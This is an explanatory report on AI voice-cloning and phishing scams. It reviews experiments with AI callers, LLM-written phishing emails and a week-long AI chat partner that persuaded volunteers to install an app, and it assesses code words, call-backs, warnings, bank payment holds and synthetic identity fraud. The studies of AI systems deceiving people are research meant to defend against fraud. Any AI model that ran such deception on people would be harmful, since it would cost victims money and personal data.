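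A real call can also be a conversation, which should help the listener. Ruth can interrupt, ask about last Thanksgiving and notice a strange delay before the answer. The results for longer and unscripted clips suggest that laboratory scores understate what she could detect in a long exchange. But the supposed relative has to stay on the line, which didn't happen in the calls to DeStefano and Del Mastro. Most of the cloned voices in the experiments were also generated from typed text, but with voice conversion, a human caller can supply natural pauses and quick replies.

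The listeners in the Berkeley experiments averaged 35 years old, and those in the distraction and training experiments were all under 40, far younger than the victims of the Massachusetts ring. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners up to 77, but few of them were likely to be that old. Gohsen and colleagues cite earlier research in which older people detected fewer fakes. Many people in their eighties have some hearing loss, so the published scores probably overstate how well the people whom distress scams most often target can detect a cloned voice.

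## Simulated scams: do people comply, and what does AI add?

People can mistake a cloned voice for a relative's without losing any money. Jennifer DeStefano was sure she heard her daughter but paid nothing, while hundreds of people paid the Massachusetts ring after hearing strangers read from a script. To lose money, Ruth Talbot, the invented grandmother, has to believe the story about Ben, get the cash and hand it over without phoning anyone who knows where he is.

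Suppose that 80% of grandmothers accept the voice, half of those believe the story, and a quarter of the believers go through with the payment. A clone that deceives eight listeners in ten would then get money from one in ten:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10

Researchers can learn only about the 80% from listening experiments. To learn about the rest, they have to stage a scam and watch what people do. They can't take anyone's savings, so they ask for something less harmful, such as a few digits, a click or an app download.

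### Calls in a familiar voice

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports the experiment closest to a distress scam. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends and cloned the voice of one person in each pair. The other person then received a scam call in that voice, apparently from a number they trusted. The researchers found that the familiar voice and number together were highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Participants thought the scam would work especially well in a family emergency, and they saw a code word as the only ready defence.

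The findings are themes drawn from what participants said, and seven calls are far too few to estimate how often such a scam would succeed. If four of seven people complied, the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 90%. The calls also combined a familiar voice with a trusted number, so they can't show how much the voice added. For example, Ruth might believe a fairly poor imitation of Ben if his name is on her screen.

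A proper test would randomly assign people to hear either a cloned voice or a stranger's, with the same story and caller ID. If the stranger succeeded with 5% of people and the clone with 10%, researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would struggle to get approval for a study that frightened that many families.

### Scam calls without cloning

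Researchers have staged larger experiments with ordinary scam calls. In March 2017, Tu, Doupé and colleagues had an automatic dialler ring 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University (*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, 2019). The staff did not know about the experiment. A recorded message asked them to press 1 and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded that someone had pressed a key, but not which one.

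Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 148 (58%) went on to enter digits, or 4.9% of all the numbers called. A few said they had made the digits up. The researchers subtracted 37 people who said afterwards that the call hadn't convinced them, leaving 111 (3.7%) whom it may have tricked. Most calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must have been higher.

The researchers tried ten versions of the call on 300 phone numbers each, and the story seems to have mattered most. A message about a tax lawsuit, sent from a local area code, possibly tricked six people. A message about withheld pay, supposedly from a payroll office and sent from the same area code, possibly tricked 21. When the phone also displayed the office's name, the number rose to 31, but that increase could be due to chance. The paper's abstract calls spoofed caller ID a key factor with a significant effect,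 but the paper's statistics support a narrower claim, that the lawsuit message worked better from a toll-free number than from a Washington one (12 people possibly tricked, against two).

Using a human or a synthetic voice made no clear difference. With the lawsuit message, the human recording possibly tricked six people and the synthetic voice two, too few for a reliable comparison. The synthetic voice also imitated the robotic voices in scam calls of the time, so the result is weak evidence about modern clones.

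These were university employees at work, whereas distress scams mostly target older people at home. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, tested 644 people in the Chicago area with an average age of almost 86. They belonged to a long-running study of ageing at Rush University but didn't know about this experiment. In late 2021 they received letters, some also received emails, and a live caller rang each of them up to twice. The caller claimed to work for a fictitious "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and said there had been suspicious activity on the person's file.

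203 people answered or rang the number in the letter. Of these, 97 were sceptical and 106, or 16.4% of the whole group, were not. Someone could be counted among the 106 just for talking to the caller without raising doubts, so the 16.4% doesn't show how many would have lost money. About 12% of the whole group gave personal information. Close to 5%, or roughly one in six of those who spoke to the caller, gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

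People who engaged without scepticism had the lowest scores on a test of scam awareness, even when Yu and colleagues excluded participants with dementia. The researchers think their figures are probably too low, because real scammers name real agencies.

In both experiments, around 5% of the people called gave, or appeared to give, part of their Social Security number, though neither used a voice clone. The rate for a distress scam could be higher, because a call about a grandson in jail is more upsetting than one about a problem with a file. It could also be lower, because withdrawing $9,000 takes more effort than reading out four digits and leaves more time for doubts.

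### When AI makes the call

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested phone calls made entirely by an AI system, ViKing. It combined a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with speech recognition and a synthetic voice. They paid 240 volunteers to play a secretary at an invented company. Each volunteer took three calls, including one scam in which ViKing tried to get the chief executive's direct number, a password or a Social Security number, all fictitious.

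In total, 124 people (52%) gave away the secret information. Warnings reduced the rate, from 77% among people told only to act professionally to 33% among those given the most explicit warning, that phone scammers had already targeted the company.

This 52% isn't comparable with the 5% in the earlier experiments, because ViKing's participants had agreed to answer the phone, were playing a helpful employee and had nothing of their own to lose. No group received the same calls from a person, so the experiment also can't show whether AI did better or worse than a human scammer.

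Its most useful result for families may be that many people evidently didn't treat an artificial voice as a reason to refuse. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of the 240 participants, or about 197 people, said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Only 116 participants had kept the secret, so at least 81 of those who said they had noticed the AI had given the information away. Some of them may have noticed only in a later call, or overstated their insight in hindsight. Similarly, some listeners in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues assumed that a bank would use an artificial voice.

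A realistic voice seemed to help the scam a little. People who found ViKing's voice more lifelike were more likely to have disclosed something, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). However, they rated the voice after the calls, and those who had disclosed something may have preferred to remember the caller as convincing.

### Emails written by AI and by people

Email experiments are easier to run and more often include a human comparison. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in a deceptive email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote, and 56% for AI emails made with human help.

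With about 25 people in each group, the true difference between AI and the experts could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The experts also sent their whole group the same message offering a research collaboration, while the AI looked up each recipient and tailored the message. The AI matched the experts using more personal detail, so the result doesn't show that it wrote equally well. All the participants had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more willing to click.

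Heiding then worked with reporters on a test with older people. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, 108 volunteers received emails written by chatbots, and about 11% clicked. One was Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, who couldn't explain why he had followed a link about discounts for older people that he didn't need. The reporters had picked the nine most promising emails out of several dozen. Reuters also cites the security firm Proofpoint's figure that 5.8% of the test emails companies send their own staff succeed, but those are different emails sent to different people. The test shows that chatbot emails can work on older people, but it can't show whether they work better than scam emails written by people, because nobody received one of those.

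In the largest experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues started from email addresses, used software to collect information about the owners, and sent AI-written messages to 7,700 people. According to a blog post by Phishing Tackle, which sells anti-phishing training, personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

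Personal detail can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written emails containing increasing amounts of information about their jobs and colleagues. The odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28% with each of the three increases in detail, roughly doubling overall. But details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious. Likewise, a caller who gets the name of Ben's university wrong might be less convincing than one who doesn't mention it. The participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the study is better evidence of why detail persuades people than of how often it does.

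### A week of conversation

Some scammers spend weeks befriending a victim before mentioning money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of this in which 22 volunteers texted with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

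This is the strongest evidence that AI can be more persuasive than a person in something like a scam, but only about ten people followed the AI's recommendation, compared with four who followed the human's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better.

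The trust scores are harder to dismiss. Volunteers trusted the AI significantly more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener". The AI could reply attentively to each volunteer all day, which a scam worker with dozens of victims may not be able to do.

The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked. All 34 they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff still handled the stage where victims invest their money, and forced labour was cheaper than using AI to hold the conversations.

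| Experiment | Approach | What counted | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Recorded call | Entering digits | 4.9% of numbers called | Ten versions of the call |
| Yu and colleagues | Human caller | Giving part of a Social Security number | Close to 5% of people called | None |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | AI caller | Disclosing an invented secret | 52% | Four levels of warning, no human caller |
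| Heiding and colleagues | AI email | Clicking | 54% | Human experts 54%, ordinary spam 12% |
| Reuters | AI email | Clicking | About 11% | None |
| Gressel and colleagues | AI chat | Installing an app | 46% | Human partners 18% |

### Belief, volume and choice of targets

AI could increase the harm from scams by making them more convincing, by letting criminals attempt more of them for the same money, or by helping criminals choose better targets. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

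Researchers have mainly measured whether people believe written messages. Emails written by AI did about as well as emails written by human experts, and an AI chat partner did better than lightly trained people. These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well be more persuasive. No comparable measurement exists for cloned voices. The seven pairs show that a cloned voice calling from a trusted number can persuade people, but nobody has shown how many would have believed a stranger telling the same story.

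The experiments measure what scams cost to run, but not how many criminals attempt. A ViKing scam call cost about 39 cents in 2024 and lasted 109 seconds on average. A human caller earning $13 an hour would cost about the same for that time, which helps explain why scam compounds hadn't replaced their workers. But software can make many calls at once, incurs no wages between calls, and will probably get cheaper.

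At 39 cents a call, a scammer who takes $5,400 from each victim, as Del Mastro's did, would cover the cost of the calls with one success in about 13,800. Hiya's survey and the FBI complaints imply 3,500 or more calls per victim, and 3,500 automated calls would cost about $1,400, so cost alone doesn't rule out that many calls. But ViKing used ready-made voices, so the 39 cents doesn't include the work of finding relatives' recordings to clone.

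Heiding and colleagues use an economic model, not records of actual earnings, to calculate that AI could make deceptive emails up to 50 times as profitable when criminals target large groups. Targeting many people also attracts attention. In Arizona, the journalism school spotted the fake calls in under three hours, and the university's telephone office began blocking them less than two hours later because they were overloading its lines.

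The choice of targets has been studied least. Czybik's and Francia's experiments show that personal details can make a message more effective, but the researchers chose the recipients in advance. A scammer would also want to know who is likely to answer, has savings and won't ring a relative first. Criminals already try to work this out without AI. The call lists in Montreal included ages and incomes, and workers in the scam compounds asked new contacts about their jobs, families and investments so that managers could decide whom to pursue. None of the experiments tested whether AI chooses victims better than such a call list.

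Because of these differences, consent checks at voice cloning companies could help against only some scams. A company can ask customers to tick a box saying they have permission to copy a voice, or it can require a fresh recording of the speaker reading a set sentence. Requiring the recording would make it harder to clone Ben's voice from a birthday video, at least through that company. But it wouldn't stop a system like ViKing, which doesn't need to copy anyone's voice, or scams by email or text.

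## Trials of warnings, code words, call-backs and payment delays

A household can protect itself against distress scams with a call-back or a code word, both of which are free. The reasoning behind both is good, but nobody seems to have tested either in a trial. Researchers have run more experiments on warnings and lessons about fraud. Most of the evidence on measures taken by banks and phone companies comes from comparing totals before and after a change, which is much weaker evidence than a trial.

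### Why call-backs and code words should work

The argument for calling back rests on four assumptions. The first is that the caller controls the call that reaches Ruth Talbot, the invented grandmother, including the voice and perhaps the number on her screen. The second is that he doesn't control what happens when she dials her grandson Ben's number herself. The third is that Ben, or someone who knows where he is, will answer. The fourth is that Ruth will make that call before she pays.

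The premises about the phone line are nearly always true, and are more secure than those about what people will do. Caller ID spoofing changes the number Ruth sees but doesn't divert the calls she makes. A criminal could still intercept her call by stealing Ben's phone or taking over his number. On some landlines, a caller who stays on the line can remain connected after Ruth hangs up, so it is safer to ring back from another phone. These methods take more work than a typical distress scam.

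A voice clone copies how Ben sounds but not what he knows, so a caller who gives the family's code word is probably Ben, as long as the family has kept it secret. The check only works if Ruth thinks to ask for the word and Ben remembers it.

Neither method requires Ruth to hear whether a voice is fake. To see how much this helps, suppose there is an even chance that the caller is a scammer. Suppose also that the real Ben would remember the word 80% of the time in an emergency, and that a scammer would know it 2% of the time. If the caller gives the right word, the chance that he is Ben is:

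0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.02) ≈ 0.98

If he gets it wrong, the chance that he is a scammer is:

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83

At the hit and false alarm rates in the Berkeley listening experiment, Ruth could be only 63% or 65% sure whether a caller was Ben by listening alone. A code word would work far better, even if Ben forgot it one time in five. But about one in six callers who failed the test would be the real Ben, so a wrong answer is a reason to call him back rather than refuse to help.

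### When the plan goes wrong

*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups with 37 residents of an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States, aged 70 to 94. Many already checked suspicious stories by ringing relatives they trusted, but some pointed out that the relative might not answer. One said she would ask the caller who else in the family knew, and then ring that person.

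This is a good question because a scammer who wants secrecy has no safe answer to it. If nobody in the family picks up, Ruth can look up the jail or hospital's number and call it. An hour's delay would do little harm in most real emergencies, since hospitals don't require gift cards before treating people.

Sometimes the caller won't let the victim hang up, as in the faked kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter. A second person, such as Del Mastro's husband, could ring the relative from another phone. But a parent who believes her child's life is at stake may not dare to disobey the caller.

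Excuses are harder to deal with, because scammers prepare them. In the Massachusetts script, the grandson has one five-minute call from jail, so ringing his mobile would seem pointless. A caller could blame a forgotten code word on a blow to the head. Asking a family question instead sometimes works. When one woman in LaRubbio's focus groups told a caller that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, he hung up. But the Massachusetts callers were ready to answer that they were the oldest.

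Code words can also leak. If the family shares the word by email, anyone who breaks into the account can find it. Ruth could give it away by asking "Is it pineapple?", or by saying it when the caller asks her to prove who she is. The person asking for money should always be the one to say the word. If scammers knew the word 20% of the time, a caller who gave it would be only 80% likely to be Ben, so a call-back would still be sensible before sending a large sum.

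LaRubbio and colleagues identify a more basic weakness, which is that people use a code word only when a call already seems suspicious. A good clone removes one reason for suspicion. A family could avoid this by agreeing to ask for the word or call back whenever anyone urgently wants money. Ruth would then check even if she felt sure that the caller was Ben.

### Widely recommended, but untested

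The FTC tells people to hang up and call the relative on a number they know. The FBI's December 2024 alert about generative AI advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase, and Starling Bank has campaigned for "safe phrases". Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* also recommends code words, as does Kimberly Hyun, the marketing professor Arshad interviewed. Stay Safe Online's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* says a safe word can stop such scams "in their tracks".

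Some official advice is less practical. In a 2026 notice about scammers who impersonate its staff, the FBI tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, but admits that a clone and the real voice "can sound nearly identical". The listening experiments give little reason to rely on close listening.

No published trial appears to have compared families given code words with families not given them, or tested whether people remember to call back during a distress scam. The only evidence is anecdotal, such as the case of the woman with three grandsons. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and partially sighted people, one participant's family agreed on code words after fake emergency calls reached older people she knew. This shows that some families will adopt code words, but not that code words protect them.

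A trial could be useful without frightening anyone. Researchers could ask half of 1,000 families to choose a code word, then phone the grandparents six months later to see how many remember it. With the families' consent, a grandchild could later call from an unfamiliar number and ask for a small sum, and the researchers could record whether the grandparent asked for the code word or called back.

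### Warnings tested with staged scams

Experiments on warnings give some idea of whether people act on advice weeks after hearing it. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* summarises one of the most realistic, a 2014 study by Scheibe and colleagues. All the participants had fallen for telemarketing scams before. Older volunteers rang some of them to talk about fraud and warn them about a particular scam, while a control group got no warning.

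Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned both groups with a fake offer to help them apply for a federal grant, for a fee of $279. The assistant had worked as a professional telemarketer, and the participants hadn't agreed to take part (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020, *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*). The assistant asked people only to accept a package containing an invoice, which is a smaller step than paying.

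People who had received a warning were less likely to accept the package without reservation. Warnings about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but they had an effect only at two weeks, not at four. Warnings about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, but they mainly led people to accept sceptically, and those people may still pay. Stanford's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The experiment included no honest offers, so it can't show whether the warnings also put people off genuine ones.

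The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by a committee of officials, academics and companies, reports mixed results from other staged scams. In a small 2016 experiment, people who had received a leaflet about fake technical support and an ID holder with a warning on it were no better at resisting such a call two weeks later. Over half of them gave the caller a number from the back of their ID.

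In a more encouraging 2003 AARP experiment, people who had made up their own plan for getting off a telemarketing call responded less to a later staged offer. Telling people to picture the caller as a robber in a ski mask had no such effect. Ruth might therefore benefit more from practising the words "I'll ring you straight back" than from hearing another frightening story about voice clones.

### Lessons tested with questions

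Most education trials ask people what they would do, which makes them easier to run. The best documented is *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021), which randomly divided about 2,000 American adults into three groups. One watched a three-minute video about investment fraud tactics, another read the same information, and a control group got neither. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest in several offers, from 1 to 10.

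The control group rated their interest in the fraudulent offers at 5.4 on average, compared with 3.2 in the video group and 3.0 among the readers, a drop of about 40%. The lesson also reduced interest in a genuine investment, but by much less, from 5.1 to 4.8 in the video group and 4.5 among the readers.

Six months later, the effect had disappeared among people who had seen the lesson only once. Half of those who got the lesson had been assigned a reminder after three months. The reminder group's interest in the fraudulent offers was still about 0.55 points (9.5%) lower than the control group's, roughly a quarter of the original effect, and they were no less interested in genuine offers.

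The reminder had no clear effect among the third of participants who scored lowest on tests of reasoning and vocabulary. Those who had only read the text rated their chance of losing money in a fraudulent investment about six percentage points lower than the control group did, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Even after the reminders, all the groups found the fraudulent offers more attractive than the genuine ones.

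*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested a lesson closer to the advice behind a call-back, teaching people to pause over urgent requests and check them through another channel. Aydin gave this three-minute lesson to 76 American adults, while 75 others learned about passwords, updates and backups. Both groups then answered 18 questions. The first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), usually considered a medium effect.

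When an email supposedly from the chief executive asked for gift cards, 80% of the first group chose to check with the executive, compared with 65% of the second. For an urgent request from the finance department, the figures were 86% and 84%. Everyone answered straight after the lesson, without the pressure of a call from a frightened relative. Checking was also the best answer to all three email questions, so people who had become suspicious of everything would have scored just as well.

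The two other recent trials used practice instead of plain instruction. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ROLESafe, a training programme for people aged 50 and over in China. All 144 participants read about common signs of fraud. Some then chatted with an AI playing a scammer, some advised an AI playing a victim, and some read a scam conversation. A control group did nothing more.

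The helpers were best at spotting signs of fraud in new examples, and the people who had faced the AI scammer also did better than the control group. For helpers compared with controls, a rough conversion of the published statistics gives a correlation of about 0.5 between helping and scoring higher, which is a large effect. Among the 84 people who returned about a month later, there was no significant difference between groups. The trained groups hadn't clearly got worse, and the follow-up may have been too small to detect a lasting benefit.

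The test contained no honest messages, so it couldn't measure excessive suspicion. In 29 of 66 conversations with the AI scammer, the participant lost interest and ended the chat. That would be a success in real life, but in the test it counted as a missed lesson because the participant saw fewer of the signs the test covered.

In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a mobile game with 3,000 people in India, using genuine offers as well as scams. Some participants played the game for about 15 minutes, some watched and read ordinary safety advice, and a control group played a game unrelated to fraud. The anti-scam game improved people's ability to recognise scams more than the advice did, and this advantage remained in a second test 21 days later. Both the game and the advice initially made people more suspicious of genuine discounts and cashback, but this effect had worn off by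 the second test. The researchers apparently retested only these two groups, so some of the lasting improvement could have come from having taken the test before.

| Trial | What it measured | Soon after | Later | Honest offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheibe and colleagues | Response to a staged scam call | Not tested | Fewer full acceptances at two weeks, mixed results at four | Not tested |
| Burke and colleagues | Stated interest in investing | Down about 40% | No effect at six months, or down 9.5% with a reminder | Slightly less interest at first, none of it lasting |
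| Aydin | Quiz answers | Up 7.9 percentage points | Not tested | Not tested |
| Deng and colleagues | Spotting signs of fraud | Better in two of three trained groups | No difference at one month | Not tested |
| Roy and colleagues | Judging scam and genuine scenarios | Moderate improvement | Still better at 21 days | More suspicion at first, gone at 21 days |

### Knowing about a scam and still falling for it

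People can remember a warning without using it, as Daiku and colleagues showed with 162 people in Japan. They told some participants about an invented trick, in which advertisers supposedly make readers gullible by printing white letters on a black background. All the participants then saw a white-on-black advertisement for bottled water, and either read it carefully or did sums at the same time.

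The warning raised careful readers' average rating of how manipulative the advertiser was from 4.20 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. It made little difference to distracted readers, whose average was 4.35 without the warning and 4.47 with it. Yet 96% of those who had received the warning recognised the trick's name afterwards, so many of them evidently remembered the information but didn't connect it with the advertisement. Ruth could likewise fail to think of her family's code word while "Ben" was crying, then remember it the next morning. But being distracted by sums is not much like being frightened, and the advertisement didn't ask anyone for money.

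Daiku and colleagues also cite a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims already knew about the method that deceived them. Whether this means warnings fail depends on how many people who weren't victims also knew. If 90% of them did, people who knew about the method would be about 73% less likely to become victims than people who didn't, but if 70.7% did, knowing would make no difference. A stronger sign that warnings fail is that 67.4% of the victims said the possibility of a scam hadn't occurred to them at the time.

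### Call labels and warnings during a call

Phone companies can try to warn Ruth before she answers. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, they check whether a call really comes from the number it shows, and a phone may then display a mark such as "Verified Number" or "Scam Likely". This could expose a caller who fakes Ben's number, but not a stranger who calls from his own number and claims to have borrowed a phone. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which the verified mark helped people decide whether to trust a call but didn't help them work out what the caller wanted. The labels are also sometimes wrong, so a genuine call can be marked as a likely scam.

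In 2024, Google previewed a feature that uses AI on the phone to listen for familiar scam patterns. It can show a warning during the call, for example that banks never ask customers to move money to keep it safe. An advantage over voice detection is that a script about bail and a gag order stays the same whether a clone or an actor reads it. But a grandson who really had crashed his car might use many of the same words, which could trigger a false warning.

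Sharevski and colleagues tested spoken versions of such warnings by calling 72 people, half of them legally blind, with a recorded scam. Some heard no warning, some heard a short one, and some heard a longer one that explained the scam. Only two people pressed 1 as the recording asked, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time.

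The researchers conclude that the warnings work, but the experiment couldn't show any benefit because nobody pressed 1, even in the group without a warning. In the Arizona experiment, people at about 5% of the numbers called entered digits. If a warning halved that rate, researchers would need around 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Warnings and name checks at the bank

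A bank gets involved later, when Ruth is already convinced and the scammer may still be on the phone. The FTC review suggests that warnings are unlikely to work well at this point, because people stop noticing warnings they see often and are less likely to comply under stress. In interviews, people who had bought gift cards for scammers said they had seen the warning signs in the shop, but the scammers had told them to ignore the signs.

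Better-designed warnings help somewhat. The review describes an experiment on a real payment platform in which people were less likely to ignore a warning that seemed to be about their own transaction than a general one. Warnings that interrupt the payment and force a decision also work better than ones a customer can close. Such experiments can show that one message works better than another, but not how many distress scams either would stop.

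Since 2020, large British banks have also checked whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. Australian banks began introducing a shared version in 2025, although some already had their own. The check should work well when a scammer poses as a known company but uses someone else's account. It is less useful in a distress scam, because the caller can give Ruth the account holder's real name and describe the account holder as the bail bondsman.

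### Delaying the payment

A payment delay is promising because it gives Ruth time to calm down and call back, even if she didn't think of it during the call. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* cites experiments in which time limits in fraudulent messages made students more likely to respond. It is reasonable to expect a bank's delay to have the opposite effect, but those experiments didn't test this.

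The benefit of holding a payment should depend on how quickly the victim discovers the fraud. Del Mastro discovered it in less than six hours, so even a one-day hold might have saved a payment like hers. Someone may believe in a fake investment for months, and a one-day hold would then make little difference. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

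Delays also affect honest customers. Suppose one in 2,000 payments to new recipients is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 60% of those but also 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million payments, the bank would stop 300 frauds and delay 9,995 honest payments, or about 33 for every fraud stopped. This may be acceptable if each delay lasts a few hours, but not if it causes people to miss a house purchase. A scammer who expects a delay can ask for cash instead.

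Singapore's main banks offer a version that customers set up in advance. Customers can lock part of their savings so that nobody, including themselves, can transfer it online until they unlock it in person or through another slower check. The lock would limit how much Ruth could send while she was frightened, even if she didn't recognise the scam, though she could still go to a branch to unlock the money.

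No randomised trial appears to have measured how much fraud payment delays or savings locks prevent. The FTC committee left these measures out of its review and called for more public research on them.

### What national totals can show

Without trials, governments tend to judge these measures by whether losses fell afterwards. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023, and reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. This large fall is encouraging, since reported losses were rising in the United States. But Australian banks, phone companies and police changed many things at once, so the totals can't show which changes helped. The banks' shared name check can't have caused the fall, because it didn't exist yet.

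Police in Singapore recorded scam losses of about S$652 million in 2023 and S$1.1 billion in 2024, even though the savings locks had been introduced in late 2023. A single cryptocurrency theft of around S$125 million accounted for part of the increase. Losses then fell by 13% in the first half of 2025, compared with the same months of 2024. This fall came before a new law took effect on 1 July 2025, giving police the power to restrict the bank account of someone who refuses to believe that they are being scammed. If the law had started six months earlier, people would probably have credited it with the fall.

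The effect of Britain's refund rule is similarly hard to measure. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that payment fraud fell by £73 million after the rule took effect in October 2024. But according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, the number of authorised payment fraud cases had already fallen by 20% in 2024, to about 186,000, although the rule was in force for less than three months of that year. The rule could still have contributed, since banks knew it was coming and may have tightened their checks early.

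A better test would compare payments that the rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't, such as international transfers. If fraud fell only among the covered payments, the rule would be a more likely explanation. If fraud rose among the other payments by as much as it fell among the covered ones, scammers had probably just changed how they took the money.

### Refunds and frozen transfers

A refund protects a household's savings, but the scammer still has the money. The British refund rule could also prevent fraud because it splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers, which it largely lacked when only the victim lost money. Refunds might also make customers less careful, though someone who has been through a distress scam is unlikely to risk another just because they could get a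 refund.

The high refund rates that the regulator reports don't show whether fraud has become less common. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and a bank can usually deduct up to £100. It wouldn't help someone like Ruth in Britain who handed cash to a courier or read out the numbers on a gift card.

US victims of authorised payment fraud often get no refund, so their best hope is to have the money stopped before the criminal withdraws it. An FBI team contacts banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2024 it tried to stop $848 million in about 3,000 cases and froze $562 million, or 66%, down from 71% in 2023.

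These high rates apply only to the cases the team took on, which tend to be recent transfers to accounts it can trace. The $562 million was about 3.4% of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, and freezing money doesn't guarantee that the victim gets it back. If Ruth has wired money, she should ring her bank as soon as she realises it was a scam, before she fills in any forms. She is unlikely to recover any cash she has handed over unless there is an arrest.

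Scammers also target victims who are trying to get their money back. The FBI's 2026 notice describes AI-generated videos of a senior FBI official that direct people to a copy of the bureau's complaint website. The fake form collects a name, contact details, the type of scam and the amount lost, with a promise that someone will be in touch. The real complaint centre has no social media accounts, never contacts victims directly by phone or email, and never charges for recovering money. The FBI advises people to type the centre's address into the browser instead of using a search engine, where a sponsored result may lead to a copy.

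## Account fraud: bank records and tests of identity checks

Banks hold the best records of account fraud, but they can record only the fraud they recognise. Although victims of distress scams usually find out soon, a lender may never realise that it lent money to a synthetic identity.

For years they also defined it in different ways, which made losses hard to count, so in 2020 the Federal Reserve brought together 12 fraud experts to agree on a definition. The Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* gives that definition, published in April 2021. Synthetic identity fraud means combining personal details "to fabricate a person or entity in order to commit a dishonest act", whether the gain is money or something else. Someone who invents a person to rent a flat fits this definition, but the published loss estimates deal almost entirely with unpaid credit.

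### How an invented person gets credit

"Karen Doyle", the invented woman from earlier whose Social Security number belongs to Ruth Talbot, has no credit history. When she first applies for a card, the lender asks a credit bureau about her, finds there is no record, and normally turns her down. But the bureau creates a credit file for Karen in response to the enquiry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), so the next lender to ask will find a record of her.

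The thief keeps applying until a lender, sometimes one that specialises in risky customers, gives Karen a small credit line. He repays it on time for months or years, and her limits rise. Some criminals speed this up by having the invented person added to someone else's well-run account. Finally he borrows as much as he can and disappears, which the industry calls "busting out".

Criminals committed this kind of fraud on a large scale long before generative AI. In 2013, US prosecutors charged 18 people over a ring that had built more than 7,000 synthetic identities and used them to get over 25,000 credit cards. The ring kept 1,800 postal addresses and set up 80 sham companies. It stole more than $200 million, or roughly $29,000 per identity. AI could probably do much of the paperwork for such a scheme more cheaply.

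### What happens to the owner of the number

The lender usually loses first, because it has already paid for Karen's purchases and has nobody to collect from. Ruth doesn't owe the debt if she can prove she wasn't behind Karen. Other customers may pay a little, since businesses pass their losses on through higher prices, according to the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025).

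Criminals prefer numbers belonging to people who rarely check their credit, such as children, older people and homeless people. If Karen's number belonged to Ruth's five-year-old granddaughter, Mia, nobody would have much reason to look for a credit file in Mia's name for the next 13 years. When Mia applied for a student loan, she might discover that someone supposedly born in 1988 had defaulted on several credit cards under her number.

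Credit bureaus and lenders generally assume that the first person to establish credit under a number is its rightful owner. Mia would therefore have to prove that the number was hers, and might need to pay a lawyer. The Federal Reserve also lists rejected tax returns, refused disability benefits and errors in health records as possible consequences.

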